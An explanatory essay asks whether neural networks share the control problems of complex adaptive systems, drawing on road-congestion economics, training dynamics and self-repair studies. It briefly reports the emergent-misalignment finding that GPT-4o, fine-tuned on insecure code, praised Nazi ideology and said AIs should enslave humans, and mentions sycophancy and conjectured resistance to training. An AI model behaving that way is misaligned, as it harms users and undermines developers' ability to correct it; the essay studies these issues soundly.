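# Whether neural networks share the control difficulties of other complex adaptive systems

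## The claim and the terms it uses

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change in response to each other and to their surroundings. Economies, ecosystems, cities and ant colonies are the usual examples, and people who try to manage them often get results they didn't intend. For example, when a city widens a congested road, the extra space draws in new drivers and the road fills up again. Since 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and some other AI researchers have argued that deep neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are also complex adaptive systems, and that anyone trying to make them safe should expect similar trouble.

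Language models do change in ways their trainers did not intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to answer some unrelated questions with praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful in ways its developers never wanted), compared with none of the original model's. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on a longer list of 48 questions that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

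Drivers reacted to the new lanes and cancelled the benefit, whereas the change to GPT-4o took effect but also spread to behavior that nobody wanted to change. Much of the dispute about neural networks is over whether this kind of spillover is a reason to expect them to counteract changes as well.

### Control, feedback and emergence

Control means bringing a system to an intended behaviour and keeping it there, with known side effects. The road-builders got the behaviour they wanted but could not keep it. Betley and colleagues' training run would not meet this definition even if someone had wanted exactly that insecure code, because its side effects were not known.

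Feedback is a causal loop in which a change in a system acts back on itself. Negative feedback damps the change, and positive feedback enlarges it. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, illustrates negative feedback with bees that fetch water. A returning bee has to find another bee to take its load. If too many bees have gone for water, the returning bee waits longer and is less likely to signal to the others where the water is, so fewer go out. Hendrycks illustrates positive feedback with a rich investor who earns more, reinvests the return, and earns more again.

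Policy resistance is the tendency of a system's own responses to undo part or all of an intervention. The obvious mechanism is negative feedback, but the term covers only feedback that works against what somebody was trying to do. For example, if a park brings in a predator to eat an invasive species, policy resistance occurs when the invasive species breeds faster in response and its numbers recover. If the predator also eats native animals, that is a side effect rather than policy resistance.

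Emergence causes more confusion than the other terms. Broadly, it means that a whole has properties its parts lack. Hendrycks writes that a hundred army ants on bare ground walk in circles until they die, whereas tens of thousands behave as a colony. Writers on language models often use the term more narrowly. The review *Emergence* (2025) traces this usage to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that sudden jumps in test scores have little to do with emergence in any technical sense. They grant that there is no single accepted definition, but say that emergence requires at least a new, coarser description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a fluid by bulk properties such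 as total mass and pressure and ignores the individual molecules.

How worrying emergence looks depends on which meaning one picks. Steinhardt treats it as an obstacle to control, because if the behaviour of the whole does not reduce to the behaviour of the parts, nobody can trace a failure to a part and fix it there. Krakauer and colleagues think it helps, because coarse descriptions are what allow people to control systems, as when engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics. These positions are compatible, because a system can have properties that no part has before anyone has found the coarse variables that would make it manageable, which is a natural starting point for a new kind of system.

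### How developers make and change a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are the same for every input. The input, such as a piece of text, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (without it, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer). The results are the layer's activations, which vary with the input and are passed to the next layer. In a large language model, this happens many times, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

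Training is the search for good weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what they wanted. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

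A toy network with only two weights, one after the other, shows a feature of this rule that matters later. Let the output be w₁ × w₂ × input, with input 1, target 6, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The output is 2 and the loss, taken as the squared error, is 16. The slope for w₁ is 2 × (2 − 6) × w₂ = −16, and for w₂ it is 2 × (2 − 6) × w₁ = −8. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ rises to 1.8 and w₂ to 2.4, the output becomes 4.32, and the loss falls to about 2.8. Note that w₁ moved twice as far as w₂, and that it did so because w₂ was twice as large. Where a weight goes next depends on where the others are now. Steinhardt says that the weights and layers of a network "co-evolve", and this is the literal content of the phrase. (Whether it is enough to put a network in the same class as a city is a separate matter, and formal criteria for complexity do not settle it as quickly as one might hope.)

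Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts each next token. Most of what the model can do comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite answers to questions or, in the experiment above, insecure code. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than copying examples, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second network trained to imitate those raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. In each case the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

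Prompting is a different sort of intervention because it changes a network's activations but not its weights. For example, a user can get a much better answer by putting three worked examples before the question.

### Three systems under one name

People on both sides of the debate use "neural network" to mean different things. Sometimes they mean a network in training, whose weights keep changing after a developer intervenes by adding a penalty to the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss in whatever way is available from the current weights, which may not be the way the developer intended. If policy resistance exists here, it would look like a penalised behaviour returning in another form as training continues.

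Sometimes "neural network" means a trained network with fixed weights. If a researcher switches off part of it (an ablation), the remaining weights don't change to compensate. Later layers may still compensate by behaving differently, but only within a single pass through the network. Hendrycks notes that large language models stay fixed after training, and contrasts them with what he calls online models, which keep learning from new data. He does count a model's response to worked examples in a prompt as adaptive behaviour. That adaptation lasts only as long as the text that prompted it, unless surrounding software saves the text and feeds it back in. He also expects strong incentives to make language models keep learning, because retraining is costly and a fixed model goes out of date.

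Sometimes the claim is about the deployed network together with its users, the software around it, and the company that will train the next version. Nobody doubts that this larger system is complex and adaptive, because it includes people. Users rephrase requests that the model refuses, and developers read the transcripts and retrain. Steinhardt's example is a writing assistant that makes one style of prose easier to produce than others. The style spreads, text in that style enters the training data, and the next model favours it more strongly. Hendrycks describes nested complexity, in which one complex system is embedded in another.

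Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. When users get around a filter, that shows how users behave, but it does not settle whether anything in the weights resists training. Likewise, a critic who points out that a file of numbers cannot resist anything has said little about training or deployment.

### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave an early and fairly full statement of the claim in 2022. They defined complex systems as systems of many interacting components with emergent collective behaviour, and listed deep learning models alongside power grids, social insects, cells and financial systems because of features they share. Networks spread each function over many units and store it redundantly. They have very many weak, nonlinear connections. Their internal content develops in training without anyone specifying it, their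 performance follows regular scaling laws, and unplanned abilities appear as they grow. As examples of adaptivity and feedback, they cited models that learn from examples in the prompt or keep learning after release, programs that improve by playing against themselves, and training with humans in the loop. Some of these examples concern the network and others its surroundings. Hendrycks and Woodside drew maxims from this, many of them taken from *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book on how systems fail. One was that people usually cannot predict how a complex system will fail from its structure, so safety work needs experiments as well as theory. Much of their essay was about how to steer the AI research community, which they also considered a complex system.

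Hendrycks had been a doctoral student in Steinhardt's laboratory. In 2023, Steinhardt turned the idea into an argument about control.

1. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
2. Complex adaptive systems resist attempts to steer them, or respond unpredictably.
3. The traditional engineering remedies, which are reliability, modularity and redundancy, do not cure this.
4. So making neural networks safe will take additional measures, of kinds that engineers do not ordinarily use.

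(The measures he proposed range from leaving some systems unbuilt to training models to have limited aims.)

He attributes the difficulty of steering such systems to emergence and feedback loops. Feedback can counteract an intervention or turn a small input into a large effect. Emergence means that order arises without a central controller, so there is no obvious place to intervene. Several parts also often do the same job, as when traffic redirected from one street moves to the streets nearby.

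Steinhardt argues against the engineering remedies on the same grounds. A government can make its messaging more reliable by testing it on many audiences, but a counterculture may still form against it. Redundancy helps in an aircraft, where a spare part takes over from a broken one, but in a system that one wants to change, the spare parts keep the old behaviour going. Modularity, the degree to which a system's parts can be changed separately, would help, but he thinks it is almost impossible to achieve where everything interacts. He cites the separation of powers in the United States, where the branches of government have over time found ways to assert power beyond their original scope. This example is weak because a partial remedy is still worth having, and things might have gone much worse with no separation at all.

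The other examples have a problem too. Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 had produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control, and that he then edited the text. The examples can still be true, and economists have measured induced traffic, for instance. But they describe an unnamed city, an unnamed park and central banks in general, with no dates or figures, so they can only illustrate the claim that complex systems are hard to control. Evidence for the claim has to come from research on roads, ecosystems and markets.

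That claim also risks being true by definition. Hendrycks's working definition of a complex system is one with emergent features that nobody can, in practice, derive by analysing its parts in isolation. If a system qualifies only when it defeats that kind of analysis, complex systems are hard to predict by definition, and what remains to be shown is that neural networks qualify. If complex systems are instead defined as having interacting parts that adjust to one another, the definition doesn't include difficulty. The claim about control then needs evidence from cases, and the cases are mixed. A post on the blog The Roots of Progress gives infectious disease as a counterexample. A few antibiotics work against many species of bacteria because the species share basic mechanisms, vaccines exist for several of the deadliest diseases, and people have been growing safer from infection for about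 150 years. Bacteria do evolve resistance, as the post acknowledges, and new pandemics arise, but this is still a large amount of control over a system that adapts to interventions. Achieving it took many attempts, each informed by the last, whereas Steinhardt's examples mostly stop after one. His premise seems right about the first straightforward intervention but much less secure about one that follows many earlier attempts.

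Steinhardt observed in 2023 that neural networks often learn redundant copies of a single function and that new behaviours appear with scale. He also reported that researchers noticed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, only after large automated evaluations, and that false statements presented as fact had persisted despite every attempt to remove them. Finding a behaviour late is a failure of prediction. Only the persistence of false statements resembles resistance, and a fault can persist simply because nobody has found the right fix.

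He also addressed the objection that neurons, unlike drivers or firms, are not agents with interests of their own. His first answer was that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can seem to defend itself against treatment. His second was that a model in use interacts with people and firms, which are already agents. The second answer is plainly correct, but it concerns the deployed system. Only the first concerns the network itself, and it was a conjecture in 2023.

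Steinhardt conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals (results that a whole system acts to bring about, though no designer or part specified them) were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks. He expected both to arise and thought developers should start preparing before they did.

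## Whether a neural network fits the definition

Steinhardt's argument starts by classifying neural networks as complex adaptive systems, so it matters how that class is defined. The most usable test comes from the philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner, who separate the conditions for complexity from the products of those conditions. In *Measuring complexity* (2019), they state that a complex system has every one of the conditions and at least one of the products.

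The conditions are:

- numerosity, meaning many parts and many interactions between them;
- disorder;
- feedback, meaning that how the parts interact now depends on how they interacted before;
- non-equilibrium, or openness, meaning that the system exchanges something with its environment and often has an outside driver.

Disorder has the least settled meaning. In the article it mostly means randomness, or lack of correlation between parts. Henschen (2021), in *Essay Review*, interprets it in Ladyman and Wiesner's book as the absence of central coordination or control over the interactions. The products include self-organisation (order that arises from the interactions of the parts), nonlinearity, robustness, memory and adaptive behaviour. Since adaptive behaviour is optional, a system can pass this test without being adaptive.

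### A network in training

In 2023, an AI safety researcher applied the rule to a network in training, whose weights are still changing under gradient descent. Numerosity is easy to show, because large models at that time had hundreds of thousands of neurons (units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result) and up to about a trillion weights, compared with around 100,000 bees in a beehive. Openness is also fairly easy to show, because training data and error signals keep arriving from outside.

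Feedback takes more explaining. Each training step has a forward pass, in which activations travel from input to output as described earlier, and a backward pass, in which an error signal travels the other way. Each neuron adds up the error signals that reach it, weighted by the connections they came through, multiplies the total by the slope of its own nonlinear function, and passes the result further back. The slope of the loss with respect to any one weight is then a simple product:

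slope for a weight = forward signal sent into the connection × backward signal at the neuron that receives it

Suppose neurons A and B both feed an output neuron that adds up its weighted inputs. A sends 3 through a weight of 2, and B sends 1 through a weight of 1, so the output is 7. If the target is 10, the squared error is 9 and the backward signal at the output is 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. The slope of the error is 3 × −6 = −18 for A's weight and 1 × −6 = −6 for B's. With a step size of 0.01, A's weight rises to 2.18 and B's to 1.06. If the earlier layers stay the same, the same input now gives 7.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76.

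The signals that pass between two neurons change how strongly those neurons interact next time. This is feedback in Wiesner and Ladyman's sense. It also meets their requirement that the interactions run on a similar time scale to the system as a whole, since the weights and the loss both change at every training step.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without using this rule. They treat training as a dynamical system in which the weights are the states of the parts, the training data are the environment, and the update algorithm is the law of motion. They find that this system has three properties scientists associate with complexity: feedback, sensitivity to the starting weights, and sensitivity to the data. They conclude that neural network learning is essentially a complex system, but acknowledge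 that scientists still disagree about how sophisticated the interactions in such a system have to be.

### Whether one loss amounts to central control

The weakest step is the claim that a neural network is disordered, in the sense of having no central control. The argument is that the formula above needs only two signals, both available at the connection itself, and that no weight's update depends on how the other weights are about to change. The analogy is a hot beehive, where each bee reacts to the heat on its own and the hive cools down without any bee in charge.

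However, the backward signal arrives locally but depends on the output of the whole network. If B had sent 4 instead of 1, the output would have been exactly 10, the error would have been zero, and A's weight would not have changed, even though A sent the same signal as before. The software calculated the change to A's weight from the network's output and a target that somebody supplied, and it did the same for every weight in one synchronised sweep.

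A shared signal does not by itself make control central. Hive temperature and market prices are shared signals, but they depend on all the bees or all the buyers. Developers, by contrast, choose a network's loss and can replace it. Wiesner and Ladyman describe the traffic lanes that ants form as self-organised because no mechanism directs the ants centrally, whereas they attribute orderly checkout lines in a supermarket to a centrally managed system, although customers there still pick their own line. Training seems closer to the supermarket, because a single objective that somebody chose directs all the weights, even though nobody decides what a particular weight should do.

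Neural networks can follow rules that are much more like the ants', though ordinary training doesn't work this way. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) describes a network in which quiet neurons strengthen their incoming connections and very active neurons weaken theirs. A critical state is roughly the border between signals that die out and signals that run away. Networks that started on either side of this border moved towards it, although nothing in the system measured how far away it was.

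It is unclear how much this should count against classifying neural networks as complex systems, because Ladyman and Wiesner's framework is itself disputed. Kinney, reviewing their book *What Is a Complex System?*, reads them as treating disorder as neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that demands every condition. Henschen objects that they never give sufficient conditions. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in an earlier paper also titled *What is a complex system?*, listed necessary conditions and warned that these might not be jointly sufficient. It is therefore hard to be confident in excluding networks under the disorder condition or in including them under the rule. For anyone who wants to steer a network, the label matters less than the fact behind the dispute, that training can adjust every weight using one loss, whereas ecosystem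 managers have no comparable means of control.

The rule also requires one product. Robustness is the safest choice, because deleting a few neurons or weights usually leaves a network working. Nonlinearity is a less safe choice. The equations that govern the weights during training are nonlinear, but Wiesner and Ladyman warn against confusing nonlinear equations with nonlinearity in complex systems. A chaotic pendulum, for example, obeys nonlinear equations but need not have any of the features of a complex system.

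*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) gives direct evidence of order forming during training. It tracked which neurons' activities rose and fell together. Many became correlated within about 10 training steps, and an extensive network of correlated neurons had formed by about step 100. By the end of training, at around 200,000 steps, this network had become smaller and more compact. Nobody specified that pattern, but Wiesner and Ladyman point out that a measure of order cannot show where the order came from. Whether to call the pattern self-organised therefore depends again on whether the loss counts as a central controller.

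### After the weights stop changing

Most people who use a language model use one with fixed weights, and the verdict changes at that point.

| Condition | In training | One pass, fixed weights | Writing text, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many parts and interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No central control | Disputed | Arguably yes, since no loss directs the pass | Arguably yes |
| Feedback | Yes, through the weights | No | Only through the text |
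| Openness | Training data and errors | The input | The user's messages |

Wiesner and Ladyman hold that complex systems are always dynamic, though they often produce static order, as bees produce honeycomb. By this reasoning, a neural network's finished weights, stored in a file, are static like the honeycomb and so are not a complex system on their own.

Running the network brings back some activity, but not necessarily feedback. In the feed-forward networks that Stein and Raidl discuss, signals travel in one direction without loops, so a neuron's output can't come back to affect it during a pass. On a strict reading, then, such a network is not a complex system while it labels a photograph. A chatbot fits the definition better because it adds each token it produces to the text and then processes the longer text. Its output becomes its input, so an odd early sentence can distort the rest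 of an answer. Wiesner and Ladyman mention this computational notion of feedback, but as one that other writers use.

The case that a neural network has feedback is strongest during training, which is also when developers can control the network most directly. This is a problem for the argument from complex systems.

### The word "adaptive"

Steinhardt's claim is about complex adaptive systems, which can be defined much more strictly. *Defining Complex Adaptive Systems* (2024) reviewed 12 studies selected from more than 18,000 search results, found no consensus on a definition, and proposed a two-stage checklist. In the first stage, a system counts as complex if it has many interdependent, interacting agents that behave nonlinearly. To count as adaptive too, it must have agents that act without a central authority, respond to their surroundings, pursue goals and communicate. The system must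 also have memory, learn and adapt, show these abilities as a whole, develop through an evolutionary process, and exhibit self-organisation and emergence.

A neural network fails the definition at the start of the second stage, because a neuron that multiplies and adds has no goals. The deployed system fits the definition better because it includes people, who have goals.

I would be slow to count this as a refutation, though, because the same checklist rejects ant colonies.

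The checklist excludes ant colonies and the human brain. It gives the queen's special role as a reason why ants are not autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with Wiesner and Ladyman's view that nothing controls the ants centrally. Ant colonies are among Hendrycks's main examples, so he cannot have this definition in mind. The checklist also describes a complex adaptive system as one that no person designed, yet it accepts "smart cities" built from engineered digital services.

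Disagreement of this kind is normal in the field. Estrada's *What is a complex system, after all?* cites one text that calls a modern airplane one of the clearest examples of a complex system and another that says a Boeing jet is complicated but not complex. Kinney suggests that complexity may be a cluster concept, with clear examples such as beehives but no exact boundary. Neural networks would then be a borderline case. They share many features with the clear examples, and further analysis of the word would not settle whether they are complex systems.

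### Why membership proves little about control

Hendrycks's working definition, as noted earlier, nearly makes complex systems hard to predict by definition, and some engineering definitions do so outright. SEBoK's *Complexity (glossary)*, part of an online reference for systems engineers, includes a definition of complexity as a measure of how hard it is to understand a system's behaviour or predict the effects of changing it. To show that a neural network is complex in this sense, one would first have to show that the effects of changing it are hard to predict, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

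Wiesner and Ladyman's rule avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention difficulty. One can count a system's parts and trace its feedback without knowing whether anybody has managed to control it. Stein and Raidl also treat difficulty as a consequence of complexity rather than part of its meaning. They first identify feedback and sensitivity in training, then argue that these make training hard to understand.

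However, some familiar systems that have been called complex are easy to control. Ladyman and Wiesner count matter among their examples of complex systems. A box of gas has about 10²³ degrees of freedom, but Kinney notes that a model with three can describe it, and engineers control gases routinely. Krakauer and colleagues think this sort of coarse description makes control possible. Henschen's example is a magnet, in which each site tends to line up with its neighbours. Many physicists regard such systems as complex, though Henschen uses the magnet to question the list of features and notes that Ladyman and Wiesner seem to deny that its order is spontaneous. Even so, the magnet has very many interacting parts, and somebody outside can control its overall order by setting its temperature alone.

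A system can also be hard to predict without being complex. A tiny difference in how a chaotic pendulum starts, for example, can make its later motion unpredictable. Steinhardt could correctly reply that gases and magnets, which are complex but manageable, do not adapt. But his argument would then depend on adaptation, and someone would have to show that neural networks adapt in the relevant way.

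### What would show a shared difficulty

Measurements can make progress where definitions can't. The most direct one is the share of an intended change that the system undoes:

share undone = 1 − (effect that lasts ÷ effect if the rest of the system had stood still)

Suppose a developer trains a model to reduce the rate of a fault in its answers from 40% to 10%, and the rate rises to 25% as training on other tasks continues. The rise undoes 15 of the 30 percentage points of improvement, or one half. A fraction of zero would mean no resistance, and a fraction above one would mean that the intervention had backfired. The developer would also have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as new training data that taught the fault again.

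The researcher has to measure side effects separately, by testing behaviours that nobody meant to alter and recording how many changed and by how much. As with the insecure-code experiments, the result depends on the choice of tests, so the researcher should fix the list before seeing any results.

A third measurement compares the proxy with the aim. If a model's ratings keep rising while its answers, judged independently, stop improving or get worse, then optimising the rating has made it a worse measure of the aim. The independent judgement is also a proxy, but the model has not been trained to optimise it.

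Finally, researchers can measure forecast error by writing down what they expect an intervention to do, carrying it out, and comparing the result with the forecast. They also need a crude forecast for comparison, such as "the present trend continues", because the size of the error alone doesn't show whether a better forecast was possible or whether the crude one would have done just as well.

These measurements can be made without deciding whether a network is a complex system. But networks need to be compared with ordinary software as well as with ecosystems and economies. Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, also breaks in unexpected places when somebody edits it, and it is not usually considered a complex adaptive system. Developers would learn something new from the comparison only if neural networks resembled the fishery more than the payroll program, and for similar reasons.

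## Feedback that cancels an intervention

Economists have decades of data on how much added traffic offsets the effect of building roads. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) uses federal records from 1983, 1993 and 2003 on how many lane-kilometres of interstate highway 228 American metropolitan areas had (a kilometre of four-lane road counts as four) and how far people drove on them. Over those twenty years, the average area's lane-kilometres grew by about 12%, but average daily traffic per lane nearly doubled, from 4,832 to 9,361 vehicles.

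Those totals don't show that roads cause traffic, because planners may build where they expect growth, or build to prop up a declining city. Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity, the percentage by which traffic rises when lane-kilometres rise by 1%, in three ways. Comparing areas with each other, after allowing for population and geography, gave 0.86. Comparing changes within areas from one decade to the next gave 1.00. For the third estimate, they used only the differences in today's road networks that three old maps could predict: a 1947 plan for the interstates, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Old routes influence where highways run, but railway builders in 1898 weren't planning for commuters a century later. This method gave 1.03, their preferred estimate, with a standard error of 0.11. The result depends somewhat on the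 map used. The expedition routes alone give 0.75, and the 1947 plan alone gives 1.10.

An elasticity near 1 leaves congestion where it was because congestion depends on traffic per lane. Suppose a city adds 10% more lanes. If traffic stood still, each lane would carry about 9% fewer vehicles. With an elasticity of exactly 1, traffic also rises by 10% and each lane carries as many vehicles as before. With an elasticity of 0.86, each lane carries about 1.3% fewer, so the extra driving has still undone roughly 85% of the relief. (Steinhardt's version of the example has congestion ending up worse than before. That would need an elasticity above 1, and an estimate of 1.03 with this much uncertainty can't establish it.)

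The new traffic comes mostly from people and firms driving more. For a 10% expansion, Duranton and Turner attribute between 19% and 29% of the additional traffic to trucks, between 9% and 39% to households driving more, and between 5% and 21% to people moving to the area. Traffic diverted from other roads makes up at most 10%. The same response should also cancel other attempts to reduce traffic. If a new bus service takes some drivers off the road, other drivers should fill the space they leave, and Duranton and Turner found no evidence that public transport reduces driving.

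Earlier studies of American counties, metropolitan areas and states generally found a smaller response, with an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, although Duranton and Turner argue that those studies dealt less well with cause and effect. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, a commentary opposed to urban highway expansion, cites later work on the United States and Japan that found values near 1. Even when the response is complete, the new road carries more trips, but it doesn't achieve the city's aim of speeding up traffic.

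### How much a feedback cancels

Suppose an intervention would change something by 10 units if the rest of the system stood still, and the system pushes back by 4 units for every unit of change that remains. The remaining change is then 10 minus 4 times itself, which comes to 2. In general:

net effect = direct effect ÷ (1 + feedback gain)

The gain is the amount of pushback per unit of remaining change. The share undone, defined in the previous section, is gain ÷ (1 + gain), or 80% here.

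In a simple model of supply and demand, the gain for a road is the product of two sensitivities: how much travel costs (including time) rise when lanes fill up, and how much driving rises when travel costs fall. The share undone then equals the elasticity of traffic. An elasticity of 0.86 implies a gain of about 6, and the older range of 0.3 to 0.7 implies gains from about 0.4 to 2.3. An elasticity of exactly 1 requires an infinite gain, which means that people keep adding trips until driving is no quicker than it used to be.

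An intervention can also disappoint without any feedback, because of inertia or redundancy. A loaded barge has inertia, so it is hard to push, but once moved it stays where it is. A building with two staircases has redundancy, so people can still get upstairs when the owner closes one. Unlike drivers, neither the barge nor the spare staircase acts against the change. More effort overcomes inertia, and closing the second staircase overcomes redundancy, but a strong feedback will cancel most of any additional effort.

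### Training at the edge of stability

The gain formula assumes that the system settles down. Gradient descent does not always do so, because its steps can be too long for the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves. Take a loss of ½ × c × w², where w is a single weight and c is the curvature. The slope is c × w, so one training step gives:

new w = (1 − step size × c) × w

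The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature to stay below 2 ÷ step size. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If the curvature is 15, each step moves the weight past the minimum to a point half as far away on the other side, and it soon settles. If the curvature is 25, each step moves it to a point one and a half times as far away, and the swings grow. Halving the step size to 0.05 raises the threshold to 40, so the weight then settles even with a curvature of 25.

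In a real network the curvature differs from one direction to another, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the one that can make training unstable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness while training networks on their full set of examples at every step. Sharpness tended to rise to about 2 ÷ step size and then hover there or slightly above. The loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over longer ones, whereas in the one-weight example training above the threshold would have diverged.

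Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why it doesn't. The one-weight example holds the curvature fixed, but in a network the curvature depends on the other weights, which also change during training. If a second weight, v, replaces c, the loss becomes ½ × v × w². The slope for v is then ½ × w², so gradient descent lowers v whenever w isn't zero, and lowers it faster when w is swinging widely. With a starting point of w = 1 and v = 25 and a step size of 0.1, w swings out to about −9 after seven steps, but v has fallen to about 17, below the threshold of 20. Three steps later, w is within 0.1 of zero. In a real network, other parts of training then push the sharpness back up, and the cycle repeats.

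This is true negative feedback, and researchers understand it unusually well. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for the path that training follows once the swings are averaged out, and these equations closely predict the course of real training runs.

It also cancels an intervention. A developer who halves the step size from 0.1 to 0.05 gets a wider margin of stability, because the threshold moves from 20 to 40. If training continues for long enough, the sharpness tends to rise towards 40 and use up the margin, much as drivers fill a new lane. Measured by the margin that remains, the cancellation can be nearly complete, as it was on the interstates. (The result is cleanest when every step uses all the data. With small random batches, which developers of large models use, sharpness usually levels off lower.)

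However, the feedback cancels only a margin of numerical stability. Nothing in these results suggests that a network at the edge of stability is harder to train towards honest answers, for example, than one below it. The feedback also works partly as a control, because the developer sets the threshold and can lower the curvature by choosing a larger step size. This gives developers more control over curvature than a city has over its drivers.

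### Self-repair after an ablation

Self-repair looks more like resistance, because removing part of the network changes its output less than expected. Today's language models are mostly transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can use. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier words, and a block of ordinary neurons then processes the result. The model turns the final total into a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

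*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found the effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, while tracing how it completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to". A few attention heads copy the remaining name, Anna, to the output. When the researchers knocked these heads out, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. Some heads also push the right name's score down. The researchers speculated that these make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

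Those negative heads explain much of the repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three of the name-copying heads and attributed 39% of the self-repair that followed to two negative heads. These had less to suppress because the name was now coming through more weakly. Some of the remaining repair came from heads that had contributed little before and now began to supply the name. Only these heads look like backups, since the negative heads were doing the same thing as before on a weaker signal.

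In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, on a different task. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded the score of the model's preferred answer. They also calculated how much that layer had been adding to the score directly. In most layers, the ablation lowered the score by less than this direct contribution, although one would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, and probably more, since later layers rely on earlier ones.

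At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, most of the change in attention came from a single later layer, and the other attention layers hardly responded. Late neuron blocks normally lower the score of the leading answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the original loss explained 92% of the variation in later layers' responses. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how much of the score was restored.

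A figure of 70% would correspond to a gain of about 2.3. That puts the strongest self-repair at the top of the older range for traffic and well below Duranton and Turner's estimate. The comparison somewhat overstates self-repair because it uses the layers where repair is strongest and measures only the score of one token on factual questions.

The mechanism also differs from the one on the roads. McGrath and colleagues call the behaviour of the late neuron blocks a negative-feedback effect, but a single pass through the network has no loops, so the effect is really subtraction by a later part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case. One part adds 1 to a score, and a later part that reads the first part's output subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.3. If a researcher removes the first part, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by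 0.3 instead of 1, and the share undone is again 70%. But later subtraction can undo more than the whole change, whereas feedback of the kind in the formula can never overshoot once it has settled, because the pushback depends on the change that remains.

Self-repair sometimes overshoots. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens of its public training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model recovered almost nothing, and sometimes it recovered more than it had lost and predicted better without the head. They therefore reject statements such as "later heads are repaired by 70%" as too simple for their results.

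Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before scoring the possible next tokens, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing that head causes rescaling to increase the remaining score by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so rescaling has made up more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that it makes up around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers.

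The researchers first assumed that the self-repair was purposeful, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. An ablation puts a network into a state that no real input might ever produce, and some apparent repair may be an accident of that state. They also discuss a more interesting explanation, that each layer refines a provisional answer held in the running total. If an early head fails to copy a name, a later head copies it because the name is still missing from the running total. The network would then have redundancy without any components dedicated to backup. However, some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, do not seem to be repaired, which the researchers note as evidence against this explanation.

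Dropout, another possible explanation, can't account for the self-repair in McGrath and colleagues' model, because the model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, which would favor a network with backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by itself, which would also make backups useful.

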